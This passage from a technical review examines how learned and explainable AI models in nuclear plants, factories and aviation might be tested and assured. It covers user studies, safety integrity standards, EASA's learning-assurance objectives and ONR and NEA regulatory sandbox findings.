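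The language model can also introduce errors. When researchers asked it to describe the software's own screens, it once expanded "DT", the water's differential temperature, as "Decision Tree" and another time as "Digital Thermometer". It also described a panel that did not exist. The laboratory nevertheless stated in its summary that the model interpreted all areas correctly. A future experiment should include such mistakes and record how often users catch them.

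The 2024 work therefore provides evidence about ease of use but not about the accuracy of decisions or reliance on wrong advice. The 2024 report left the experiments on trust for later. In June 2025, the same seven authors presented "Human Factors Evaluation of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Maintenance User Interface" at an American Nuclear Society conference.

One design the researchers were considering looks promising. Users would enter their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, and the researchers expect trust to grow as the two match more often. Matches alone are poor evidence that the model deserves trust, because the user and the model may both be wrong. But if the correct diagnosis is known and users can revise theirs after seeing the model's, the experiment would measure how often the model leads users to correct a wrong diagnosis and how often it leads them to abandon a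 right one. VIPER already has four test scenarios in which the pump's true condition is known.

### Explained advice in factories

Experiments on factory inspection can be larger because researchers can quickly show people hundreds of products whose condition is already known. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) describes two preregistered experiments. In the first, workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments of whether products were defective, and in the second, radiologists made 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays. Some participants saw only the AI's output, while others also saw a heat map of the image areas that influenced it. In both experiments, participants performed better with the heat maps. The World Economic Forum (2023) published an account of the factory experiment, which took place at Siemens, with the headline claim that experts with explained AI outperform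 AI.

This is much stronger evidence than the Idaho studies provide because it compares the decisions of working professionals with and without explanations. The total of 9,600 assessments makes the sample seem somewhat larger than it is. If each worker made 200 assessments, for instance, they would have come from only 48 people.

According to Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, some studies suggest that people comply with false explanations. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* describes their two experiments in a simulated chocolate factory, where participants looked for faulty bars in moulds. Participants always knew whether the AI had classified a mould as faulty, so the experiments could separate the effect of the explanatory highlights from that of the classification. The researchers examined the effects of explanations separately according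 to whether the AI was right and what kind of error it made. They found evidence of both benefits and costs in fault detection and eye movements.

A highlight shows an inspector where to look, which saves time if it marks the fault. If it marks an intact bar when a different bar in the mould is broken, the inspector may look in the wrong place and stop searching.

These findings are consistent with the results from the electronics factory. An average over all products can improve even if people make more mistakes on the few where the AI is wrong, as with explanation A. Whether it improves depends on how often the AI and its highlights are wrong, and on how easily people can check them. An inspector can look at the highlighted solder joint and see whether it is damaged. A maintenance analyst at Salem cannot see the debris in the waterbox, and a chart that points to the temperature rise gives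 the analyst little to check except the same sensor. Improvements from heat maps on visible defects may therefore not apply to pump diagnosis.

*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) is the factory study closest to maintenance work, but it had only three participants, all experienced operators of automotive press lines. It compared a display that gave only warnings and error codes with one that also gave causes, indications of confidence and recommended repairs. Each operator dealt with four simulated faults on each display.

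Apak reports more balanced trust and better situational awareness with the second display. He recorded response times and decision accuracy but gives no figures for either, and states that the differences are not statistically validated. The operators saw the same faults on both displays, so they could have remembered the answers from the first. The second display also told them what to repair, which could have improved their decisions even if the explanation did not help.

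### Useful explanations that may not be faithful

A well-designed experiment can show that an explanation is useful, at least for the staff, task and model tested, but not that it is faithful, because participants never see how the model reached its output. For example, the text generator imagined earlier, which attributed every fouling alarm to debris, might still lead to good decisions at a plant where debris is usually the cause.

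An additional group of participants would help show what causes any benefit from the explanations. This group could see real explanations from other cases, or rankings from a simple rule that does not use the model. If they decide as well as participants who see the correct explanations, the benefit does not depend on the information the explanations provide about the model. The chart may simply remind people to check the readings again. If participants decide better with the correct explanations, that information matters, but some individual attributions could still be wrong.

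Evaluations therefore have to test both the model and its users. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, Boring, Spielman and colleagues propose a framework for language models in nuclear plants. It offers both system methods and human methods for verification, validation and benchmarking, from design through to monitoring in service. For a model that explains its diagnoses, the system methods could include planting known causes in the data, and the human methods could include counting how often staff follow the model when it is wrong.

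## Adapting software safety standards to learned models

Blind trials and user experiments examine a finished model. For conventional safety software, regulators rely at least as much on how engineers made the program: what they wrote down beforehand, who checked their work and how thoroughly they tested it. Several committees are now adapting the standards for this process to learned models, and aviation has the most detailed proposals.

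### How safety software earns approval

A program for a vessel with three pressure transmitters might be required to close the feed valve within two seconds when at least two of them read above 20 bar. Engineers derive such a requirement from a study of what could go wrong, and they make it exact enough that two people would agree on whether a program meets it.

Traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check that code. Engineers can follow these links forwards to find requirements that have not been implemented, and backwards to find code that no requirement calls for, which is undesirable in software that can shut down a plant.

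People who did not write the program then review it. IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, describes three kinds of independence. The reviewers form their own technical view, report to different managers and have a budget that the project cannot cut.

Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run. Suppose the code closes the valve if readings A and B are high, or A and C, or B and C. A test with A and B high runs every statement, and a second with only A high covers the case where the valve stays open. The strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires the tests to show that each reading can change the outcome by itself. Four tests achieve this: A and B high, A and C high, only A high, and only B high.

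Now suppose the programmer forgot the last pair, B and C. All four tests still pass, and they still give full MC/DC coverage of the shorter program. But if transmitter A fails low, the valve will stay open however high the pressure goes. The requirement covers any two of the three transmitters, so a test written from it would find the fault. Structural coverage measures only how much of the existing code the tests exercise, so it cannot show that the code is complete.

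Under configuration control, every version of the requirements, code, tests and compiler has an identifier, and nobody changes one without assessing the effect on the others. The plant operator can then show that the program in use is the one the reviewers approved.

### The standards and their levels

IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Engineers follow IEC 61511 when they configure an approved safety controller with ready-made logic blocks, but they must follow IEC 61508 when they write safety software in a general-purpose programming language. Developers of a neural network would presumably have to follow IEC 61508 too.

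Both standards use four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range for the average probability of failure on demand. For functions that act more than about once a year, or continuously, the range is instead for dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
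| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

If the vessel's pressure would rise dangerously once in ten years, and the plant can tolerate one rupture in 20,000 years, the trip may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which makes it a SIL 3 function.

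The target failure range for a safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole safety function, from transmitter to valve. Engineers calculate the hardware's share from records of how often components fail. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from mistakes present from the start, so IEC 61508 normally relies on a list of development techniques instead of a calculated rate. It recommends these techniques more strongly at higher levels. For example, full branch coverage is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4, while modified condition/decision coverage is highly recommended only at SIL 4. A supplier of "SIL 3 software" is therefore usually claiming that its developers used the techniques listed for SIL 3, not that anyone has measured a failure rate.

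The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. This advice applies to programs that correct faults in a running system, so it is not a general ban on learned models.

Nuclear plants use other documents, including IEC 60880, which covers software for the functions most important to safety (IEC category A). In the United States, IEEE 7-4.3.2 sets criteria for computers in safety systems, and the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.152 explains how far complying with that standard satisfies the regulator. IEEE 1012 also has four integrity levels, but it bases them on the consequences and likelihood of an error and assigns them no failure ranges. All these documents were developed for programs that people write, and the NRC has commissioned a review of its own guides for gaps.

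### What changes when a model is fitted to data

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why aviation's software standards fit learned models poorly. Most of the reasons apply equally to plants. The table lists the usual activities alongside the substitutes engineers now propose.

| Activity | What it establishes for written code | Why it weakens for a learned model | Proposed substitute |
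|---|---|---|---|
| Functional requirements | What the program must do in each case | The examples define much of the behaviour | Requirements on the data, and on accuracy within the operating domain |
| Traceability | Which lines carry out which requirement | No weight carries out a requirement | A record linking each model to its data and training run |
| Independent review | A second engineer can find mistakes by reading | Nobody can read the weights | Independent checks of labels, data handling and test results |
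| Structural coverage | Tests have run every part of the code | One input can run the whole network | Robustness tests, and tests across the operating domain |
| Configuration control | The approved program is the installed one | The same code with other data gives another model | Control of data, weights, settings and software versions |
| Control of compilers | The installed program matches the source code | Training software shapes the behaviour, and conversion can alter it | Qualified tools, or a comparison of the installed and trained models |

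Data requirements can partly replace functional requirements, which specify the correct output, by making a model more likely to learn that output. At Salem, for instance, engineers could have required fouled and healthy readings from both winter and summer, in similar proportions. A model trained on such data would have been less likely to use the season as a proxy for fouling. But the engineers would have had to suspect that the season mattered before writing that requirement.

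Training records substitute for traceability in learned models, but they provide different information. An engineer who finds a mislabelled work order can use them to list every model trained on it, but not to determine which part of a model the error affected, or how much. To find that out, the engineer has to retrain the model without the bad label and compare the results.

Independent review keeps more of its value for learned models than the table may suggest. A reviewer who cannot interpret a model's weights can still recalculate a probability from a score, and would probably have noticed that Salem's published figures did not match. A reviewer can also keep the final test data away from the developers, as ENIQ expects for weld inspection.

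Structural coverage has almost no value for neural networks. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Coverage is more useful for decision trees, because each reading follows only one path. A tree with eight end points needs at least eight test readings to reach them all. Developers of models like Salem's XGBoost could therefore make some use of coverage by investigating any end point that no test has reached.

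Robustness tests are a poor replacement because they show whether small changes in a reading alter the output but don't show whether testing has missed something. Covering the operating domain comes closer to the original purpose, but the number of combinations of input ranges grows quickly with the number of inputs. If engineers divided each of Salem's five inputs into ten ranges, they would get 100,000 combinations, and the 13,768 training samples for the pump 13B test could cover at most 14% of them. Many combinations never occur in a working plant. People who know the plant need to decide which ones matter, and they should record their reasons so that reviewers can challenge them.

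Developers also need to store the weights, not just the instructions for producing them, because repeating a training run may not give exactly the same model. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In the single-precision arithmetic common in machine learning, 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 gives 16,777,216 when added from left to right, but 16,777,218 if the computer adds the two ones first. Training involves billions of additions, and graphics processors can change their order between runs.

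Delseny and colleagues call machine-learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic, whereas Bezzecchi and colleagues say the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Both can be right, because training usually involves random choices, but a model with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. A plant can therefore control and retest a fixed model like any other program.

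### Sorting models by their role

The technical report *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) connects AI to the IEC 61508 family. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and methods for achieving those properties. For Class III, engineers cannot yet identify such properties and methods. A small decision tree might qualify for Class I, since an engineer can check every path. A neural network that detects cracks in weld scans would more likely be in Class II, and a large language model that advises operators in Class III. These placements are open to argument, and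 suppliers have an interest in arguing for a lower class.

A separate scale describes how the plant uses the technology:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, with automatic decisions possible | A model that trips a compressor |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A model that checks a trip's transmitter for drift |
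| B1 | Used only in development, with automatic decisions possible | A program that generates trip logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A program that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller for a process that has a separate trip |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A search tool for old event reports |

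Level C is easy to underestimate. Suppose a trip fails on one demand in 1,000. With a conventional controller that upsets the process once a year, an unprotected upset would occur on average once in 1,000 years. With a learned controller that upsets the process five times a year, it would occur once in 200 years, even though the trip is unchanged.

Technical reports are informative, so TR 5469 sets no requirements, including any for evidence that an explanation is correct. Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, titled "Requirements", as a project in May 2024. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* gives the scope of Part 2 as guidance on terminology, risk factors, methods and architectures. Part 3 contains examples, and voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. A specification normally needs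 another ballot after that stage. Until Part 1 is final, a plant cannot cite it as an agreed requirement.

### Nuclear proposals

The main international document on AI in nuclear instrumentation is IEC TR 63468, *Nuclear facilities* (2023). It introduces AI to nuclear engineers and describes possible uses, including virtual sensors, preventive maintenance and operational decision support. It also proposes a three-tier structure for future nuclear AI standards and a new working group to write them.

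The clauses of IEC TR 63468 on trustworthiness and on verification and validation together take up about a page. IEC states that the report "establishes no requirements", so it does not require evidence for explanations. DIN's *Nuclear facilities* (2025) made the report available as a German publication in November, but the content is still advice. A supplier's advertised compliance with it therefore means very little.

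Park, Kim and Koo (2023), in *Verification strategy for artificial intelligence components in nuclear plant instrumentation and control*, start from the regulatory guidelines for nuclear software. They note that engineers and regulators doubt the reliability of AI components because documentation and suitable verification methods are lacking. Their strategy combines verification of the development process with functional tests, both tailored to AI components.

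Combining functional tests with process records makes sense because only the records can show whether test data leaked into training, and only the tests can show how often the model is wrong. The published summary of the strategy does not mention any test of explanations, and the strategy is a research proposal that no regulator is obliged to accept.

### Aviation's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the system's requirements to the design and code, and up the right side, testing the parts and then the whole system. A learned model needs a second V for its data and training, which turns the drawing into a W.

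For a plant, the steps might be:

1. Engineers decide what the model must do, how accurate it must be and in which plant conditions, and assess the harm its errors could cause.
2. They turn these decisions into requirements on the data, then collect, label and divide the data.
3. Developers train and tune the model.
4. They test the trained model on data they have kept aside. This is the middle peak of the W.
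5. They convert the model to run on the plant's computer and test it again.
6. They install it with the surrounding software and test the complete system against the original requirements.

The fifth step deals with a problem that a single V can hide. Developers usually train a model on powerful machines and install it on smaller ones, and the conversion may involve rounding the weights. The model could therefore pass at step 4 and give different answers at step 5. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that testers cannot check for this by examining each software or hardware item separately, and must run the model in its complete software or system setting.

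The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, published its W-shaped process as guidance and calls the added work learning assurance. One objective, LM-04, calls for quantifiable bounds on generalisation, meaning on how much worse a model may perform on new data. The simplest such bound applies to one fixed model and n independent test readings. With 95% confidence:

true error ≤ test error + √(ln 20 / 2n)

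On Salem's pump 13B, the model was wrong on 10.7% of 1,566 samples. If the samples were independent, the added term would be 3.1 percentage points and the bound 13.8%, but hourly readings from one pump are far from independent. With only 20 independent test cases and the same error rate, the bound would be about 38%. The EU's Horizon Europe programme paid for MLEAP, a research project managed by EASA on concrete ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the project's final report.

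EASA also sets out which objectives to repeat when engineers move a model to a new computer or a new installation. If only the computer changes, they can reuse the evidence about data collection and training but must redo the implementation objectives. If they install the model somewhere new, they need to examine how the operating domain differs, collect and label data to cover the differences, and verify the model again. A plant could adopt this approach almost unchanged. Moving the Salem model to a station on another river would count as a new installation, even if the pumps were identical.

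### A small network for choosing an altitude

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications. In one case, Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Aviation software is graded from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where the effects are minor, and this function was level D. Collins gave the FAA the network's design and intended use, its operating conditions, a description of its training data and process, and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method for showing that the network met the rules.

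The network does the job of a slower conventional algorithm. If the algorithm's answers are acceptable, Collins can generate as many test cases as it likes with known answers. A fouling model has no such reference algorithm, so the project is encouraging mainly for models that speed up an existing calculation.

Nuclear engineers have networks that imitate a slow reactor simulation. EASA calls such models surrogate models and adds two objectives for them. The applicant must establish how accurate the original calculation is, and must identify and reduce the extra uncertainty that the surrogate introduces. If a simulation is within 10 °C of the true temperature and the surrogate is within 3 °C of the simulation, the surrogate could be wrong by as much as 13 °C, so a supplier who quotes only the 3 °C leaves out the simulation's own error.

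### The status of aviation's documents

EASA's W-shaped process comes from Issue 02 of its concept paper, which covers AI that assists people or works with them. EASA does not present the paper as definitive guidance. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and has asked for comments by 12 August 2026.

Formal rules are further behind. EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

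The joint industry standard is also late. The European body EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE International calls it ARP6983. It follows a W-shaped process similar to EASA's, and its drafters drew on earlier work such as AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

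The first issue of ED-324 will cover only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. It will also exclude levels A and B, where failures are most serious. EASA takes the same position for its first approvals. Aviation and nuclear levels don't correspond exactly, but a supplier who cites ED-324 to support a reactor trip system that uses a learned model would be applying a draft to a kind of use that its committee has excluded.

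### What the documents demand of explanations

Reviewers of hand-written software have little need for a separate explanation because they can read the source code from which the compiler produces the installed program. Explanations of a learned model usually come from another program and can be wrong even when the model is right. A standard that calls for explanations therefore also needs to specify how to check them.

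EASA has the most detailed objectives on explainability. It separates the explanations that developers, regulators and investigators need from those that users, including maintenance engineers, need. Its first nine objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09, cover the first group. Under EXP-01 and EXP-02, the applicant lists who needs explanations and why. The reasons should include finding leftover bias and showing the absence of unintended behaviour. Under EXP-03, the applicant must "identify and document the methods" that meet those needs.

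Most of the other objectives would count as monitoring in a plant. EXP-04 calls for each output to include an indication of confidence, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty. EXP-05 to EXP-07 require the system to check that its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits. EXP-08 and EXP-09 cover recording, so that investigators can reconstruct the order of events. These objectives are useful safeguards, but a model can meet all of them and still give an explanation that names the wrong sensor.

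None of the nine includes a test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. EASA's examples of suitable methods include saliency maps. Guided Backpropagation produces such maps, and an applicant could document it under EXP-03 even though it failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. An assessor who knew about this problem could reject it, because a map that does not depend on the model cannot reveal the model's bias.

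EASA lists five attributes for explanations shown to users: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and "validity". Only validity concerns correctness. EASA's definition of explainability also calls for "reliable" information on how an application "produces its results", which, read literally, excludes an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. However, Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. The applicant still has to propose a test of validity, and different tests can give different results.

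The table compares the documents as they stand in autumn 2026.

| Document | Status | Evidence demanded that an explanation is correct |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 61511 and 60880; IEEE 7-4.3.2 and 1012; Regulatory Guide 1.152 | In use | None specific to learned models |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024, informative | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Last recorded stage: committee draft of Part 3, April 2026 | Nothing binding yet |
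| IEC TR 63468 | Published May 2023, informative | None: it "establishes no requirements" |
| Park and colleagues' strategy | Research proposal, 2023 | None named in the published summary |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance; Issue 03 proposed | "Validity" for users' explanations, with the tools left to the applicant |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | None named in the committee's 2025 outline |

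The committee's outline for ED-324 leaves human factors out of the first issue, so that issue probably won't cover explanations for users. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on human factors, also targeted for December 2026.

Plants could fill part of this gap with rules they already have. IEC 61508 covers the software tools that engineers use during development. If an error in a tool could hide a defect, developers have to assess how the tool might fail and how much they rely on it. A program that computes SHAP values to look for faults in a model is such a tool. Its assessment could review the background data, test whether the program identifies planted causes, and check how its output changes when the model's weights are randomised.

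An explanation that appears beside a live alarm is part of the product, so the plant could write a requirement for it and test that requirement like any other. For example, the plant could require that when the display shows a sensor as the main reason for an alarm, replacing that sensor's reading with a healthy value lowers the model's score by a stated amount in at least 95% of test alarms. Passing this test would not prove that the explanation is faithful in every sense, but the supplier could fail it, which is hard to do with a requirement that the explanation be "clear".

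### Whether a good process shows a low failure rate

Critics of process standards object that nobody can calculate a failure rate from a list of completed tasks. The objection also applies to hand-written software, but it is stronger for learned models because a process mostly checks a model against the requirements set for it. If the requirement is 94% correct answers, a figure Bye says might please an AI engineer, a supplier can complete every task and still deliver a model that is wrong 6% of the time. If each error were a failure on demand, this error rate would fall within the range for SIL 1 but would be at least 60 times too high for a function that needs SIL 3.

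The FAA has a similar concern about ED-324, which in its view emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to address:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the modelling data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in the outputs
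- how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

Applicants would set requirements for each and provide evidence from the system they deploy. Even this evidence may not establish a low failure rate. Showing that a function fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the minimum for SIL 3, takes about 3,000 independent demands without a failure.

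Defenders of process standards can reply that test results are only as good as the process behind them. A perfect record on 3,000 simulated accidents is not reliable evidence if some of them were in the training data, if the developers tried 50 models and reported the best, or if the plant installed a different version. Najar and Wang report high accuracy on simulated pipe breaks, but the result is hard to interpret because they do not say whether they kept each accident's samples together when splitting the data into training and test sets. Records of data handling and model versions would settle such doubts in a way that more testing on the same data would not.

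SAE International and EUROCAE also limit the possible harm by excluding the most critical functions, online learning and any use that the system's hazard assessment places above level C. This is a sensible way to introduce a new technology, but it avoids the question of failure rates for protection systems.

Process evidence can also add to an assessor's confidence before testing begins. But an assessor who starts with as much confidence in a learned model as in a conventional program is assuming that learning assurance works as well as the older process, and so far there is very little evidence either way.

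## Regulators' trial assessments

In a nuclear plant, the regulator ultimately decides whether the evidence for a learned model is good enough. Regulators have had little practice at this because few nuclear plants have put AI into operation. According to *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, examples are scarcest where AI supports safety-related functions. Several regulators have therefore held exercises, often called sandboxes, in which they and the industry work through how a plant might justify a hypothetical or planned system. No one seeks or receives permission through these exercises. They produce expert judgement about what evidence a regulator would want, but no new evidence about a model.

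### The first RegLab cycle

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, runs an international sandbox called RegLab. NEA's *International RegLab Project* describes a plan for four exercises between March 2025 and August 2027, supported by regulators and technical bodies from Canada, France, Japan, Korea, Spain, the UK and the US. Slides published by the NRC outline an earlier pilot, in which participants discussed AI that plans maintenance autonomously and AI that writes safety documents.

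The first full cycle concerned a hypothetical system that monitors live data from many sensors and flags behaviour outside the expected range. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants began with a problem statement, then developed a use case and a mock case for safety, security, safeguards (controls on nuclear material) and environmental protection. They examined these over two workshops. About 30 regulators, plant operators, vendors and technologists attended the Toronto workshop in October 2025, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

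The imagined system had four aims: to detect faults early, track changes in the plant's risk, schedule maintenance according to risk, and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits. The last aim requires much stronger evidence than the first. Suppose a plant runs 20 °C below a temperature limit because staff could miss a drift of up to 15 °C. A model believed to catch every drift above 5 °C might justify running only 10 °C below the limit. If the model then misses a 15 °C drift, the temperature ends up 5 °C over the limit. If the plant had used the model only for early warning, and staff had kept up their own checks, the same miss would have left it no worse off than before.

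According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants considered explainable AI essential for supporting a safety justification, but "insufficient" by itself where the safety implications are high. They wanted AI systems to "show their working" through quantifiable and auditable justifications.

The conclusion is sound, but the request would be too weak as a specification. SHAP values are numbers that an auditor can recalculate, yet the two sensors in the earlier alarm example swapped ranks when the engineers changed the background data. A supplier could therefore provide a quantifiable, auditable chart that still misleads the reader. To prevent this, guidance would have to specify a test, such as checking whether the explanation identifies a cause that testers planted. The RegLab participants recommended working groups to develop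 guidance, with standards for verification and validation among the priorities.

Participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for running closer to the limits. Nuclear News describes one option, hybrid modelling, in which a physics model or a set of fixed rules corroborates the AI's output. For example, a heat balance could corroborate a learned estimate of reactor power. This would be good evidence about the estimate but would not show whether the model's explanation of it was correct. If both calculations used the same flow sensor, drift in that sensor could make both wrong.

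Participants also wanted independent checks of the data, records of its origin, and tight boundaries to stop an application from operating outside the conditions it was trained on. They suggested basing expectations for AI decisions on what the industry already knows about human decisions in operations. Some saw a legal problem in giving regulators live access to plant data, because this might shift responsibility for what happens at the plant.

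### The UK pilot

ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England, ran a sandbox before RegLab began. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) announced the results in November 2023. Adelard, a safety consultancy, prepared mock safety, security and environment cases for a model that helps find defects in plant structures and for a robot that handles highly radioactive material inside a glovebox.

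Participants in the project described in ONR and the Environment Agency's report *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* did not think it possible to put a numerical reliability claim on an AI component. Where the consequences could be significant, they advised assuming that the component's probability of failure is 1.

Under this assumption, the evidence for safety has to come from parts of the system other than the model. Suppose a learned controller drives the robot's arm towards the glovebox wall in one task out of 100, and a conventional force limiter fails to stop it one time in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the arm hits the wall once in 100,000 tasks. If the controller is assumed to fail every time, the figure becomes once in 1,000, and only changes to the limiter or the glovebox can improve it. The participants' main proposal for autonomous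 operation was a containment strong enough to withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault. Showing that the arm cannot break through such a containment requires no evidence about the model.

Another suggestion from the pilot was to treat AI components as black boxes, which leaves explanations little role in the safety argument. RegLab participants, by contrast, called explainability essential. The two positions are compatible if explanations are used to find faults during development and to help users, while the safety claim rests on conventional protection.

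Other advice was to introduce the model gradually. A plant would first use it for advice and later let it make decisions that people check, gaining experience on equipment with no safety significance. ONR and the Environment Agency recommend freezing the algorithm and controlling every change. When a plant moves a model to a new use, it should assume that the old training data are inadequate unless it can show otherwise. Participants also considered having several models vote, for example by requiring two out of four to agree. Voting would help less if the models made the same mistakes.

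### Weld radiographs and nuclear waste

ONR's second sandbox ran for seven months and ended in March 2026. ONR (2026) reports that more than 20 people from ten organisations took part. They worked on applications that four nuclear companies were already considering, which gave them more technical detail than the pilot had.

| Model's task | Performance target | Check on its errors |
|---|---|---|
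| Sort weld radiographs into cleared films and films with unacceptable defects | 90% probability of detection at 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews the films with actionable defects and samples the cleared ones |
| Estimate how runny waste sludge is from video of falling drops | At least two correct out of every three drops | Qualified staff decide how full to make the container |
| Identify particular waste items for sorting | No waste in the wrong category; the model now detects about 80% | A gamma detector checks the items the model identifies |

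Finding 29 flaws out of 29 would support the weld target, as the section on blind trials showed, although participants in the pilot had thought numerical claims of this kind impossible. Supporting a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 demands, so a regulator could doubt claims of high reliability and still accept the more modest weld target.

The proposed arrangement uses two models, which makes the target harder to meet. One finds defects, and the other decides whether each defect is acceptable or needs action. If their errors are independent, each model has to handle about 95% of the actionable defects correctly for the pair to reach 90%. If the models clear two defective films and a radiographer samples 5% of the cleared films, the chance of finding at least one of them is only about 10%.

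ONR also reports that the developers used no normal images to train or test the weld models, so their tests could not measure the false alarm rate. Most welds in a plant are sound, so even a modest rate could leave the radiographer with hundreds of extra films to review.

The waste-sorting proposal depends on the order of the checks. The gamma detector should be a good independent barrier because it does not rely on AI, but if it checks only the items the model has identified, it cannot catch the roughly 20% that the model misses. The present manual process puts no waste in the wrong category. To match that, the plant would need a better model or another check on the items the model misses.

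The sludge model's developers will probably have ground truth, an advantage over the fouling models at Salem. They have not yet built a training set, but they will probably do so by dropping materials of known properties on a test rig. Using the majority result from three drops could also improve accuracy. If the model is right on 80% of drops and its errors are independent, the majority will be right in about 90% of sets. The errors would not be independent in poor light, which would probably make the model misjudge all three drops.

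ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why these approaches would be incompatible with UK regulation. It adds that whether they meet safety requirements will depend on their detailed design and use. The result is favourable, but the project started from promising cases. An ONR interviewee in Innovation News Network's *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation* explains that the short timescale led ONR to favour ideas that licence holders had already explored. One of the project's stated aims was to accelerate deployment.

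### What the UK work asked of explanations

The mock cases in the second sandbox used three main claims: the requirements are defined well enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. An explanation could serve as evidence for any of these claims, but nobody had to show that the explanation was faithful. ONR asks for clear information about what the AI is doing and its limits. It considers that transparent behaviour, clear explanations and visible uncertainty support trust, but warns that too much trust can cause errors.

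Clear explanations can themselves make users trust a model too much, as explanation A did in the invented experiment with maintenance analysts. The request should therefore also include a test of what users do when the model is wrong. Weld radiographs also allow a more direct safeguard, because a radiographer can check the model's answer against the film without relying on its explanation.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned, is less optimistic about AI components. Adelard observes that developers generally lack a specification of the component's expected behaviour and that its decision-making is opaque. Both problems make hazards hard to analyse, and testing can only partly compensate. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators, before the AI component. Operators may have to supervise and recognise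 the symptoms of a failing model, which requires more than reading a chart beside an alarm.

ONR similarly concludes from the commissioned research that researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. But it also concludes that plants could use AI in many applications if they combined it with other technologies.

The UK work and RegLab agree on surrounding a model with conventional protection, but they are not independent sources. Adelard wrote the pilot's mock cases and both the 2021 and 2026 studies for ONR, while ONR took part in RegLab and drew on RegLab's methods for its second sandbox. The agreement shows that these specialists hold a consistent view, but it supports the approach less strongly than if groups working separately had reached the same conclusion.

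### Principles from three regulators

In September 2024, ONR, the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. ONR summarises them as covering the use of existing engineering principles, human and organisational factors, system architecture, management over the system's life, and documentation of the assurance case. The summary includes no test of explanations.

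The joint paper also sorts applications into a four-box chart by how autonomous the AI is and how much its failure would matter for safety. The Salem fouling model would be low on both scales, since it advises maintenance staff about equipment that is not safety-related. A model that trips a reactor would be high on both. The chart helps a regulator decide how much evidence to demand, but not whether that evidence is good.

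### The NRC's review of its guides

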